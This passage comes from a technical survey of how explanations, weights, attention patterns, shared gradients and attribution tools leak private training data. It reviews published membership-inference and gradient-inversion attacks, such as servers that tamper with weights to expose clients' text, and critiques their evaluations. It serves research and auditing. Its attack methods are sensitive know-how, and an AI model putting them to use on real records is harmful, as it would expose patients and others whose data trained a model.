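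Real fine-tuning projects probably fall between these extremes. Minder and colleagues also tested public image-and-text models fine-tuned on questions about biomedical, food and satellite images. The biomedical model was the closest in the experiments to one a hospital might use. The traces in these models were much weaker than in the 33 artificial cases, apparently because the training examples were more varied. Even so, an agent that received the activation differences and asked no questions did clearly better than one that asked 50. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the second agent, which could send only text to models built to discuss images. No one appears to have published such a test on a model fine-tuned on real patient letters or internal company documents.

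The harm from the known leaks would depend on whether the subject of the training data is secret. A cardiology department that releases a cardiology model loses little if someone discovers that the model was trained on cardiology letters. The loss would be greater if the difference between the two models revealed a company's unannounced product or a clinic's confidential drug trial.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data takes little effort and is worth doing, but attacks improve, and publishers can't take back weights that others have downloaded. Kocher and colleagues' method appeared about ten months after the activation difference lens, and it found the subject of the fine-tuning data in models where mixing had seemed to hide it. A hospital that keeps the model on its own servers and returns only text withholds the weights, activations and full output scores that all of these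 methods depend on.

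## Membership inference from explanations and from model internals

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its public original can reveal what a private dataset was about, but not whether it included that record. The usual attack looks only at the model's outputs, and it works because models tend to make smaller errors on records they trained on. Interpretability offers further signals, including the explanations a service shows its users and the weights and attention patterns that anyone with the model can read.

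Many of the results use the *AUC*, which is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Like average accuracy, the AUC can hide how an attack performs at low false-positive rates.

### Flatter explanations for training records

One of the simplest explanations of a prediction is a list of gradients, one for each input feature, showing how much the output would change if a feature such as age rose slightly. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that the gradients within a record's list often vary less if the record was in the training set.

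Logistic regression shows why. The model multiplies each feature $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability $p$. The explanation for feature $j$ is then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j} = p(1-p)\,w_j$$

Training pushes records away from the boundary between the classes, so $p$ tends to be close to 0 or 1 for a training record. All the gradients then shrink together, because each contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$ and 0.21 at $p = 0.7$. The variance across features is proportional to the square of this factor, so it is about 450 times larger at $p = 0.7$. The attacker flags a record as a likely training record if the variance of its explanation is below some threshold.

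The formula also shows that in logistic regression the variance gives no information beyond the prediction, since anyone who sees $p$ can compute $p(1-p)$. In a deep network the prediction doesn't determine the gradients, so the explanation could carry extra information, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

Shokri and colleagues tried the attack on six datasets. It worked on purchase records and Texas hospital stays. On two datasets with few features, neither this attack nor one based on the model's error beat guessing, perhaps because the models had not overfitted. The attack also failed on photographs, where the variance differs greatly from one image to the next. To choose a threshold, the attacker can train *shadow models*, which imitate the target but whose training records the attacker knows. With three shadow models, the attack was nearly as accurate as with the best possible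 threshold.

The attack also failed against SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of an input. Shokri and colleagues suspect that such methods resist attack because the noisy copies are unlike any real data, so training hardly constrains what the model does with them. They consider this a flaw in the explanations, since a faithful explanation of a model that has memorised its data should reflect that. Later attacks extracted membership information from SmoothGrad, so at least part of its apparent resistance was due to the weakness of the first attack. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) also reports much more successful attacks on explanations from fine-tuned image models.

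### The distance to a different decision

A lender that rejects an application may tell the applicant what would have changed the decision, such as a smaller debt. This *counterfactual explanation*, also called recourse, gives an altered version of the applicant's record that the model would accept. If training pushes records away from the model's decision boundary, a training record should need a larger change than other records do.

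Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, built two attacks on this distance. The simple one flags everyone whose distance exceeds a threshold. The other allows for the fact that some people are far from the boundary whether or not they are in the training data. The attacker trains shadow models on similar data, gets a counterfactual for the same person from each, and calculates

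$$z = \frac{\log d - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $d$ is the distance in the real service's explanation, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log distance across the shadow models. An unusual value of $z$ suggests membership. The attacker needs only one explanation per person from the service and doesn't need to know whether the model's decision was correct.

The researchers tested three recourse methods on census, diabetes and home-equity credit records, with 5,000 training records in each case. The strongest result was on the credit data with a method called CCHVAE, where the second attack had an AUC of 0.679 and identified 5.13% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. On the census and diabetes data, every AUC was between 0.49 and 0.52.

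Even the strongest result is weak evidence about any one person if members are rare. If 100 of 10,000 candidates are members, the attack flags about 5 of them and 99 of the others, so only about 5% of the candidates it flags are members, compared with 1% of candidates picked at random.

In the credit example, the training records were closer to their counterfactuals, the reverse of what the researchers expected. They think the recourse method caused this. CCHVAE proposes changes using a generative model that learns to imitate the data, and such models tend to produce outputs near their own training records. If so, the leak came from the tool that generated the explanation, and protecting only the lender's model would not have stopped it. Oksuz and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which the simple stand-in model that a developer publishes to explain a complicated one can leak more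 about membership than the original.

Pawelczyk and colleagues found that distance could also be a better signal than the model's error. In experiments on synthetic data with many features, their second attack outperformed attacks with access to both the error and the correct answer. In a linear model, the distance is the size of the model's raw score divided by a measure of the size of its weights. The advantage may come from that scaling, which an attacker could perhaps imitate using the outputs, so the result doesn't show that the explanation contained more information.

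*Explanations Leak* (2026) considers attackers who use both the model's probabilities and its explanations, which is closer to the comparison needed to measure marginal leakage. In one such experiment, on recordings of brain activity, Oksuz and colleagues report that adding counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%, which is a large gain, though only in average accuracy.

### Explanations as a guide to more queries

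In *Please Tell Me More* (2024), Liu, Wu and colleagues first tested whether explanations improve an ordinary attack on image classifiers. They trained an attack model on the classifier's error and its explanations. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it identified 0.1% to 0.6% of members across four datasets, while a similar attack without explanations identified 0.1% to 0.5%. But the AUC rose from 0.72 to as much as 0.84 on CIFAR-100, a set of thumbnail photographs in 100 classes. The explanations therefore helped the attack rank members above non-members on average, but barely helped it identify members with confidence.

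The attacker uses the explanation to decide which pixels to change. The attacker replaces the most important pixels with a blend of their neighbours, a few at a time, and records how quickly the classifier's confidence falls. The attacker then repeats this, starting with the least important pixels. A classifier tends to rely more heavily on the key features of images it trained on, so removing those features should reduce its confidence more sharply. An attack model learns to distinguish training images from other images using the two curves.

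With Grad-CAM explanations, this attack identified 5.0% of members of CIFAR-100 at a 0.1% false-positive rate, ten times as many as the best earlier attack that used only outputs. But the new attack also sends the model many altered copies of each image. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Liu's group tested a version that perturbs segments of the image without using any explanation, and it too did much better than the earlier attacks. Part of the gain therefore came from the extra queries.

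In a representative test on CIFAR-100, the attack's AUC was between 0.915 and 0.931 for all seven explanation methods, even though they calculate importance in quite different ways. One would expect a wider spread if the attack depended heavily on the content of the explanations.

### DeepLeak and its defences

In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by giving their attacker only the explanations. They tested 15 explanation methods on three image datasets. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the attack identified 10.4% of members from SmoothGrad explanations on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 43.5% from Integrated Gradients explanations on photographs of traffic signs.

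These figures are much higher than earlier ones, but the set-up favoured the attacker. When the researchers took the shadow model's members and non-members from the same source, as is standard, the attack identified at most 0.52% of members on CIFAR-10. It became strong only when they took the non-members from a different source. A classifier trained on such data can learn differences between the two sources as well as signs of membership. The shadow model's training data also included a fifth of the CIFAR-10 target's training images. When the researchers removed this overlap, the SmoothGrad figure fell to 5.7%, though the results for several other methods hardly changed.

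They also ran each attack with 20 random seeds and reported the best result. This is reasonable for an auditor who wants to know the worst case, but a real attacker may not know which seed will work. The traffic-sign results also rely on only 1,500 non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows just one false alarm, and a single unusual image can change the score considerably.

The researchers use two simple defences. For explanation methods with adjustable settings, they search for settings that leak less while keeping the explanation stable. For other methods, they limit extreme values, set weak ones to zero and then add random noise. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the share of members that the attack identified from a basic gradient explanation from 18.8% to zero. Adjusting the settings of Integrated Gradients on the traffic signs helped less, and the attack still identified 15.9% of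 members.

Ben Hmida and colleagues report almost no loss of usefulness, but they measured stability, meaning how little the explanation changes when the image changes slightly. An explanation that was the same for every image would be perfectly stable but useless. A better test of usefulness would check whether people can still use the altered explanations to find a model's mistakes. The defences also lack the guarantee that differential privacy provides. The researchers tuned them against one attack, and another might get past them.

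### Whether the weights reveal more than the loss

An attacker with the model's weights can compute all its outputs, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box attack. Researchers disagree about whether it is stronger.

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that it doesn't, under an assumption about training. Training is partly random, so the same records can lead to different weights. They assumed that the probability of ending up with weights $\theta$ falls exponentially with the total error on the training records:

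$$P(\theta \mid \text{training records}) \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \ell(\theta, r_i)\Big)$$

Here $\ell(\theta, r_i)$ is the error, or *loss*, on record $r_i$, and the "temperature" $T$ sets how random the training is. Physicists call this a Boltzmann distribution.

Now compare two possibilities for a candidate record $r$, keeping all the other training records the same. If $r$ was in the training data, its loss adds one more factor, $e^{-\ell(\theta,r)/T}$, to the probability of the weights. The factors for the other records appear in both cases and cancel out. The evidence for membership is therefore the ratio

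$$\frac{P(\theta \mid r \text{ in})}{P(\theta \mid r \text{ out})} = \frac{e^{-\ell(\theta, r)/T}}{E_{\theta'}\big[e^{-\ell(\theta', r)/T}\big]}$$

where $\theta'$ ranges over the weights that training without $r$ might have produced. The denominator, which ensures that the probabilities add up to one, depends on how hard the record is for a typical model that never trained on it.

The actual weights $\theta$ appear only through the loss on $r$, so an attacker who knows that loss and can estimate the denominator gains nothing from the weights. Flagging every record with a low loss works badly because it ignores the denominator. Some records are easy for any model, and a low loss on one of those is poor evidence of membership.

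In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) argue that the assumption of a Boltzmann distribution doesn't describe how developers usually train models. That distribution arises when the training steps shrink towards zero and the algorithm adds carefully designed noise. Stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary method, takes a limited number of steps that don't shrink to zero. Its noise comes from the random choice of records in each batch, so it is stronger in some directions than in others.

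They therefore worked out the distribution that ordinary training produces near a minimum of the loss. It depends on the gradient and on the *Hessian*, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. An attacker needs the weights to calculate either. Leaving out some terms that are usually tiny, their score for a record is

$$s(r) = \frac{\ell(\theta, r)}{1+m} - \frac{1}{\eta}\left[\frac{\|v_r\|^2}{n} + 2\,v_r \cdot v_0\right]$$

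$$v_r = H^{-1}\nabla \ell(\theta, r), \qquad v_0 = H^{-1}\nabla L_0(\theta)$$

$n$ is the number of training records, $\eta$ is the step size, $m$ is the momentum setting used in training, and $L_0$ is the sum of the losses on the other training records, divided by $n$. The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ converts a gradient into an estimate of how far a record would move the weights.

The score is easiest to understand when training has converged exactly, so that the gradients of all the training records sum to zero. If $r$ was one of those records, the gradients of the others sum to the negative of its own, so $v_0 = -v_r/n$ and the bracket equals $-\|v_r\|^2/n$. If $r$ was not in the training data, the other gradients already sum to zero, so $v_0 = 0$ and the bracket equals $+\|v_r\|^2/n$. The attacker can therefore infer whether $r$ was a member from the sign of the bracket. Real training stops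 slightly short of exact convergence, which makes the signal noisier.

The experiments fit this account. At a 1% false-positive rate on a set of purchase records, the first term in the bracket alone identified 1.04% of members, no better than guessing. The second alone identified 2.63%, and the two together identified 17.6%.

Suri and colleagues compared their inverse Hessian attack with LiRA, a black-box attack by Carlini and colleagues. LiRA compares the target model's confidence in a record with the confidence of reference models trained with and without that record. The table gives the share of members that each attack identified at a 1% false-positive rate.

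| Data | Loss only | LiRA | Inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase records | 0.97% | 4.70% | 13.69% |
| Digits, odd or even | 0.97% | 2.77% | 2.61% |
| Pictures of clothing | 1.00% | 2.98% | 4.06% |

A self-influence attack also uses the Hessian, but considers only the record's effect on its own loss. It did no better than an attack based on the loss alone, so access to the weights is little use without a good way to exploit it.

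The purchase result is less decisive than it looks because the new attack also had the advantage of knowing every training record except the one in question. Its performance dropped severely without this knowledge. Suri and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the attack for auditing, where the developer can supply the data. Auditors also don't need to train reference models to use it.

They tried to separate the two advantages on 1,000 records from a smaller version of the purchase data. The inverse Hessian attack had an AUC of 0.791, while a black-box attack that also knew the other records had 0.737. They conclude that most of the improvement comes from the weights. However, LiRA scored 0.767 without knowing the other records. A black-box attacker who has those records could ignore them and get the same score, so the weights add at most 0.024 to the AUC on this test.

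The weights may be more useful in combination with the outputs. Suri and colleagues also report how often the attacks agreed on 500 members and 500 non-members, at a false-positive rate of about 5%. Their figures imply that LiRA flagged 110 members and the inverse Hessian attack 115, so neither was clearly better. But the two attacks both flagged only 42 of the same members, and they had no false positives in common. LiRA and the other black-box attack both flagged 62 members and 6 non-members. The sample is small, and finding no shared false positives among 500 non-members is compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%. Still, the weights seem to provide evidence partly independent of the outputs, and an auditor could be much more confident about a record that both kinds of attack flag.

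Suri and colleagues have shown that the earlier proof doesn't cover ordinary training. Their theorem doesn't establish how much access to the weights helps an attack in practice, and it also relies on approximations, such as assuming that removing one record leaves the Hessian unchanged. The experiments used very small models. The purchase classifier has about 22,500 weights, so its Hessian has roughly 500 million entries, while the Hessian of a language model with a billion weights would have $10^{18}$. One of the methods that avoid storing the whole matrix preserved nearly all of the attack's accuracy on the small models, but nobody appears to have tried this attack on a large language model.

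### Attention patterns in language models

Attacks on language models can use internal signals that take less computation than a Hessian. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's attention. Each attention head produces a table of how much each token in a passage draws on the tokens before it. The researchers expected attention to be more concentrated and consistent on passages from the model's training data.

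One membership inference method uses two sets of features from a model's attention heads. The first set describes how much each head's attention table changes from one layer to the next. The second describes how much the attention changes when tokens in the passage are dropped or replaced, or when an unrelated passage is added in front. A small neural network is then trained on these features, using passages known to be in the training data and passages known not to be.

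On WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, the first set of features identified 87.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, averaged over five models with 32-token passages. The best black-box attack, RECALL, identified 17.5%, and a plain loss threshold identified 6.1%.

These figures probably reflect the benchmark more than membership. WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia articles old enough to be in the training data, and its non-members from articles about events after the models were trained. Someone who had never used the model could sort many of the passages by reading them, since a passage about an election in 2023 can't have been in the training data of a model from 2022.

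A classifier that reads a model's internals is especially likely to pick up such clues. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that hidden states almost surely determine the prompt, so any sign of a passage's date or style is also in the activations. Attention patterns depend on the same hidden states. With hundreds of features and labelled examples, a classifier can learn to recognise recent topics, and its score will then look like evidence of memorisation. A loss threshold uses only one number, so it is less able to pick up differences in date.

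Zaree and colleagues also used MIMIR, a benchmark that draws members and non-members from the same large text collection. Part of MIMIR is also Wikipedia text, which allows a useful comparison. The table gives AUCs for the same model, Pythia-6.9B. The perplexity attack flags passages with low perplexity as members.

| Attack | Access | WikiMIA, 32 tokens | MIMIR, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Outputs | 0.64 | 0.64 |
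| RECALL | Outputs | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Attention between layers | Internals | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Attention after alterations | Internals | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Perplexity does equally well on both benchmarks. RECALL and the first attention attack score far higher than perplexity on WikiMIA but slightly lower on MIMIR. The two benchmarks' passages may differ in length as well as in date, but length alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop from WikiMIA to MIMIR. The attention attack scored higher on shorter WikiMIA passages, but it still scored 0.93 on this model with 128-token passages.

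RECALL's drop shows that black-box attacks can benefit from the same flaw. RECALL puts known non-members in front of a passage and measures how much the model's predictions change. If those non-members are all recent articles, they may make other recent articles easier to predict, and the attack will then separate the passages by date.

Altering the passages also gives a higher score than perplexity on MIMIR. The scores are 0.73 and 0.64 for Wikipedia, and the gap is larger for other kinds of text, such as computer code, where they are 1.0 and 0.88. These scores may not reflect membership alone. Some versions of MIMIR keep only non-members that share little wording with the training data, and this filter can itself make them differ from the members. The attack also scores 1.0 on mathematics exercises that a program generated from templates, and it seems unlikely that a model remembers nearly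 every such exercise among hundreds of billions of tokens.

Zaree and colleagues also found that the attention attack scored 0.99 on code whether or not the developers had removed duplicate texts from the training data. Removing duplicates usually reduces memorisation, so an attack that detects memorisation should become weaker. The researchers take this as evidence that removing duplicates is a poor defence, but one would equally expect the result if the classifier were detecting a difference between the two sets of text.

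The proposed mechanism is also unsettled. Zaree and colleagues report in one place that dropping tokens changes members' attention more than non-members', but write in another that members' attention tends to be more stable. A trained classifier can use a difference in either direction, so its accuracy doesn't show which description is right.

Researchers could check for this by training the same classifier on the activations of a model that was not trained on any of the passages. If the classifier still separates the two groups, it is detecting a difference in the text rather than membership. Randomly assigning records to the training set prevents this problem. Suri and colleagues trained 128 models, each on a random half of the data, so each record was a member for some models and a non-member for others. Training a large language model from scratch this way would be very expensive, but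 researchers could fine-tune one on a random half of a uniform set of documents.

A fair comparison would also have to give both kinds of attack the same labelled examples. The attention attack learned from such examples, while most of the black-box attacks it was compared with had none. To isolate what attention adds, one would train two classifiers on the same labelled passages with the same alterations, one using only the output probabilities and the other using attention as well. Zaree and colleagues didn't make this comparison. The effect of hidden features in isolation is also poorly understood, as Li, Kumar and colleagues (2024) note in *Unveiling the Unseen*. The test by Suri and colleagues with 1,000 purchase records comes closest to measuring how much access to model internals adds. The gain there was small, and the gain for large language models is still unknown.

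### From testing a record to reconstructing it

Suri and colleagues observe that learning whether someone's data was used in training is often not very harmful in itself, and that auditors mostly use membership inference as a sign of more serious leaks. The connection between membership inference and reconstruction is clearest for an attacker who knows all but one of the training records. Balle and colleagues reconstructed the missing record by solving for the one that makes the gradients cancel. The attacker can also test a candidate record for membership by checking whether the gradients roughly cancel when it is included.

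An attacker who can reliably reconstruct training records can also test membership, by checking whether a person's record is among the reconstructions. A defence that makes membership inference impossible therefore also prevents reliable reconstruction. This reasoning doesn't apply to lucky guesses or to details an attacker could fill in from general knowledge.

An attacker can use a membership test to reconstruct a record by testing a list of candidates, but the test must have a very low false-positive rate. Suppose the attacker knows everything in a record except a four-digit code, which has 10,000 possible values. A test with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 100 codes, and one with a 0.1% rate would wrongly flag about 10. For a nine-digit number, a 0.1% rate would produce about a million false positives.

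Language models can generate plausible candidates for training text. Zaree and colleagues replaced the membership test in an existing extraction method that uses such candidates with their attention test, and recovered more training text.

However, the calculation for the four-digit code probably overstates the attacker's chances. Researchers usually measure false-positive rates on unrelated records, such as two different Wikipedia passages. Here the wrong candidates would differ from the real record by only a few digits, and a model trained on the real record might produce similar results for all of them. A membership test could then correctly show that the patient's record was in the training data without identifying the right code.

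## Inputs recovered from gradients, and tools that trace outputs to training records

An attacker can recover a training record from its gradient, because the gradient of a network's first layer contains a scaled copy of the input. Unlike a membership test, this doesn't require a candidate record. Organisations exchange gradients when they train a model together. Some interpretability tools also store a gradient for every training record so that they can trace an output back to the data that influenced it.

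### One unit's gradient

Consider a unit that multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds a constant, the bias, to get $h = w \cdot x + b$. Let $\delta$ be the error signal at this unit, meaning the rate at which the model's loss changes with $h$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \delta\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta$$

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns the input. If the input is (3, −1) and the error signal is 0.5, the weight gradient is (1.5, −0.5) and the bias gradient is 0.5, so the division gives (3, −1). The attacker needs neither the weights nor the record's label.

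*Mnemonist* (Shamsabadi, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) uses the same relation to explain why ReLU networks are harder to invert. An inactive ReLU unit has a gradient of zero, which reveals nothing about the input. But when the gradient comes from a single record, one active unit in the first layer is enough to recover that record.

Recovering an input is harder when the gradients are summed over a batch. If the batch also contains the record (1, 5), with an error signal of 0.1, the weight gradients add up to (1.6, 0) and the bias gradients to 0.6. Dividing the weight sum by the bias sum gives roughly (2.67, 0), which matches neither record.

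*Federated learning* relies partly on this mixing. Each hospital or phone keeps its own records, computes a gradient on a batch of them and sends only the gradient to a central server, which updates the shared model. An attacker can recover these training records even if the model never memorises them, as with activations copied during training.

### Searching for a batch with the same gradient

Zhu and colleagues showed in 2019 that a server could recover inputs by trial and adjustment. It starts from a random batch, computes the gradient that this batch would produce, and changes the batch until its gradient matches the one the client sent. Dabholkar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *MAUI*, write the objective as

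$$X^*, C^* = \arg\min_{X,\,C}\; \mathcal{D}\big(\nabla_\theta L(X, C),\; g\big) + \mathcal{R}(X)$$

where $g$ is the gradient the server received, $X$ and $C$ are the guessed inputs and labels, and $\mathcal{D}$ measures the distance between the two gradients. The original method had no penalty term $\mathcal{R}$. Geiping and colleagues added one in 2020 that discourages abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, much as Mahendran and Vedaldi had done when they inverted activations.

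In *See through Gradients*, Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021) recovered individual photographs from batches of 8 to 48, using the averaged gradient of a 50-layer network. At the time, many researchers still thought that averaging over a larger batch was safe.

This approach took longer to work on text. As *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) explains, the search adjusts embeddings, which are continuous, and then has to convert each one into a real token, so small errors produce the wrong words. LAMP, one of the better attacks of this kind, had a ROUGE-1 score of 6.8 out of 100 on batches of eight film-review sentences with GPT-2. ROUGE-1 measures how many tokens the recovered and original texts share.

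### Whole batches of text

Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *DAGER*, scored 100 on the same test by using the fixed vocabulary to their advantage. For a whole layer with inputs $X$ and outputs $Y$, the gradient is a matrix product:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = X^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}$$

In the first attention layer, each row of $X$ is the embedding of one token in the batch, so every column of the gradient is a weighted sum of those embeddings. If the batch has $b$ tokens and the embeddings have $d$ dimensions, with $b < d$, the columns span a subspace of at most $b$ dimensions. If the error signals are linearly independent, this subspace contains the embedding of every token in the batch and almost certainly no other token's embedding.

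For example, with two tokens and embeddings of three numbers, the slice is a plane. The attacker checks whether the embedding of each token in the vocabulary lies in that plane.

Each GPT-2 embedding has 768 numbers. On a batch of 32 sentences with 391 tokens in total, this check reduced the possible opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300. A second check, against the gradient of the next attention layer, left only the 32 correct ones. The attacker then extends each sentence one token at a time and keeps the extensions that pass the second check. As in SIPIT's recovery of prompts, this works because no token's state depends on later tokens.

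The width of the model sets the main limit on the attack. On film-review sentences, the attack scored 98.0 against GPT-2 with batches of 32 sentences but only 2.8 with batches of 64, when the number of tokens approached or exceeded the model's width of 768. Against LLaMa-2 7B, which has a width of 4,096, it scored at least 98 on batches of 128 sentences from three datasets. A larger model can therefore expose more records in one gradient. BERT was harder to attack because each of its token states depends on the whole sentence, which rules out the step-by-step search. The score against BERT fell to 37.1 with batches of eight film-review sentences.

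Fine-tuning GPT-2 for two passes beforehand made little difference to the attack, which is consistent with it not relying on memorisation. Clients also gained little protection by training for several passes and sending only the total change in their weights. After ten passes over 16 sentences, the attack still scored 95.4.

### Longer texts and added noise

Sixteen long reviews can contain more tokens than an embedding has numbers, and then every token passes the check. Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, avoid this problem by working with whole sentences. They use the gradient to shortlist tokens and build candidate texts from them, favoring fluent ones. They then compute each candidate's gradient and pick the small set whose gradients sum most closely to the observed gradient.

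On batches of 16 long film reviews with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the new attack scored 76.4 on a measure of matching word sequences, while DAGER scored 31.6. The new attack scored lower, 73.5, on batches of 8, probably because Li and Li searched twice as widely for batches of 16. It still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128.

An attack that fails to separate the texts in a batch can also produce false records. In one example, DAGER turned a complaint about a film's "lack of choreography" into one about its "lack of money". If the batch held medical letters, a similar error could attribute one patient's symptom to another.

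Noise is a more serious obstacle for DAGER because even a little pushes the true embeddings out of the slice. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no check with a distance. It adjusts a guessed embedding until the embedding and the hidden states it produces are as close as possible to the slices in 15 layers, then looks up the nearest token. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for Gemma-3-4B on 16-token passages, with random noise added to every number in the gradient.

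| Standard deviation of noise | DAGER, 1 passage | TIGER, 1 passage | TIGER, 8 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 | 98.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 97.4 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 94.1 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 71.1 | 19.4 |

Noise and batching together protect much better than either alone. A ROUGE-1 score near 20 may mean very little, since the metric ignores word order and any two English passages share some common words.

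Kalikman and colleagues describe these as the first successful reconstructions in settings defended with differential privacy, but their experiment only added noise, while the standard method also limits each record's gradient first. They also tested the attack only up to a noise level of 0.001, although noise hardly affected fine-tuning in their own test until it exceeded 0.01. A developer could apparently add several times more noise than they tested the attack against, with little loss of accuracy. Li and Li's attack was less robust, and its score on single sentences with GPT-2 fell to 26.7 at a noise level of 0.0001.

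The effect of rounding gradients is less clear. Kalikman and colleagues report that DAGER recovered nothing from gradients in a common 16-bit format, while their own attack scored 94.5. Petrov and colleagues had reported scores above 99 for DAGER on two Llama models at 16 bits. The two groups used different models and thresholds, and possibly different 16-bit formats, so developers shouldn't rely on rounding as a defence.

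### Servers that choose the weights

All these attackers follow the training protocol and only analyse what they receive. A dishonest server can also choose the weights it sends to clients, and so control what the clients' gradients contain.

*LoRA*, a popular way to fine-tune large models with fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices beside them, so the client sends far fewer numbers. The width of these matrices, called the rank, limits DAGER in the same way as the embedding length does. Petrov and colleagues scored 94 to 95 with a rank of 256, but Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) note in *MineGrad* that typical ranks run from 1 to 64. At those ranks, DAGER could handle only a sentence or two.

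Sami and colleagues avoid the limit by tampering with the public model that clients download. They change how the model marks word positions, so that each column of a LoRA gradient mostly reflects the token at one chosen position. Different layers expose different positions, so together they reveal more tokens than the rank of any one matrix. The tampering can make the model train badly, but the client may not notice if training runs overnight on an idle device.

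A client could detect many of these attacks by inspecting the weights for layers full of zeros or identical rows. Dabholkar and colleagues measured how varied the numbers in each layer were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary layers scored above 0.99, and manipulated ones below 0.5. They then built an attack that avoids such patterns. It trains the final layers so that their gradients separate the features of different images, and inverts those features into pictures. The client shares gradients for only the final layers, and the reconstructions stay accurate at any batch size.

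### From an output back to its training records

Interpretability researchers use gradients to find the training records that led a model to a particular output, a method they call *training-data attribution*. An auditor might use it to find the source of a false claim, a mislabelled image or a copied passage.

The classic method is the *influence function*, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to neural networks. It estimates how much the loss on one example, $z$, would change if a training record $r$ counted slightly more in training. Cohen and Giryes (2022), in *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions*, give it as

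$$I(r, z) = -\,\nabla L(z)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(r)$$

The expression $-H^{-1}\nabla L(r)$ estimates how the model's weights would change if $r$ counted more in training, where $H$ is the Hessian, as in the attack by Suri and colleagues. Multiplying this by the gradient for $z$ gives the estimated change in the loss on $z$. A negative score means that $r$ helped reduce that loss, and a positive score means that $r$ increased it. The formula assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, so it is only an approximation for real networks.

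For example, suppose a model predicts one number, $\theta$, for everybody, and its loss on a record $r$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - r)^2$. Trained on the records 2, 4 and 9, it predicts their average, 5. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for a record is $5 - r$. For a new person with a true value of 8, the gradient is −3. The record 9 has a gradient of −4, so its influence is $-(-3)(-4) = -12$, and it raises the prediction towards 8. The record 2 has an influence of +9 and lowers the prediction, moving it away from 8.

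An attribution tool exposes training records by design, because it explains a model's output by listing them. Anyone who reads the list learns directly what the records contain and that they were in the training set. The list can be wrong about which records mattered, but the records are real and contain no details confabulated by the model. For example, a patient who asks about their own case might be shown another patient's letter as the explanation.

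How much the list reveals depends on who reads it. An auditor with the full training set learns only which records matter, while an outsider also learns what the records are. Oksuz and colleagues point out that computing influence usually requires access to both the model and the training process, so the people who can run the tool are mostly insiders. Outsiders may still see some results, however. *GraSS* (2025) lists compensation for data as one use of attribution, and a payment scheme would have to show at least some scores to people outside the company.

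Publishing only the scores may not keep the training records private. In the example, someone who knows the model and the new person's value can divide the score of −12 by 3 to get the training record's gradient, −4, and then calculate the record as $5 + 4 = 9$. In a large model, the gradient has many components, and one score gives only one equation relating them. But a user who can submit many queries and see the same record's score each time collects many equations, and a gradient recovered from them can be inverted like any other.

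### A record's influence on itself

The same formula can signal membership. If an attacker puts the candidate record in both places, the result is its *self-influence*:

$$I(r, r) = -\,\nabla L(r)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(r)$$

Training pushes the loss on the training records towards a minimum, where their gradients are small, so these records (members) tend to have a self-influence close to zero. Non-members can have very large values. The attack by Cohen and Giryes flags an image as a member if its self-influence falls in a narrow range around zero and the model classifies it correctly. They chose the range using images whose membership they knew.

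They compared the attack with others that use only the model's outputs. For classifiers trained on 25,000 thumbnail photographs, the attacks' average accuracy on members and non-members was as follows.

| Data | Correct answer means member | Learned attack on outputs | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.6% | 78.9% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.2% | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 87.7% | 97.8% | 96.4% |

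Access to the weights therefore gave no consistent advantage for these models, though it helped more with smaller training sets. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, self-influence reached 90.9%, compared with 84.9% for the best output-only attack.

The self-influence attack raises many false alarms, which these averages don't show. On CIFAR-10, it flagged every member but also 45% of non-members. On CIFAR-100, it flagged 10% of non-members, so most flags would be wrong if members were rare. This is consistent with the poor results Suri and colleagues later got with self-influence. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images also weakened the attack, until Cohen and Giryes averaged the gradient over similar alterations.

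Auditors compute self-influence to find mislabelled training records. A high score marks a training record that is hard for the model to fit. A published ranking would probably put unusual people's records near the top, even if their labels were correct.

### Stored and compressed gradients

An attribution tool computes each training record's gradient once and saves it, so that it can handle many queries quickly. *GraSS* gives the storage needed as the number of records times the number of weights. A million records and a billion weights would take 2 million gigabytes at two bytes per number, so developers compress the gradients.

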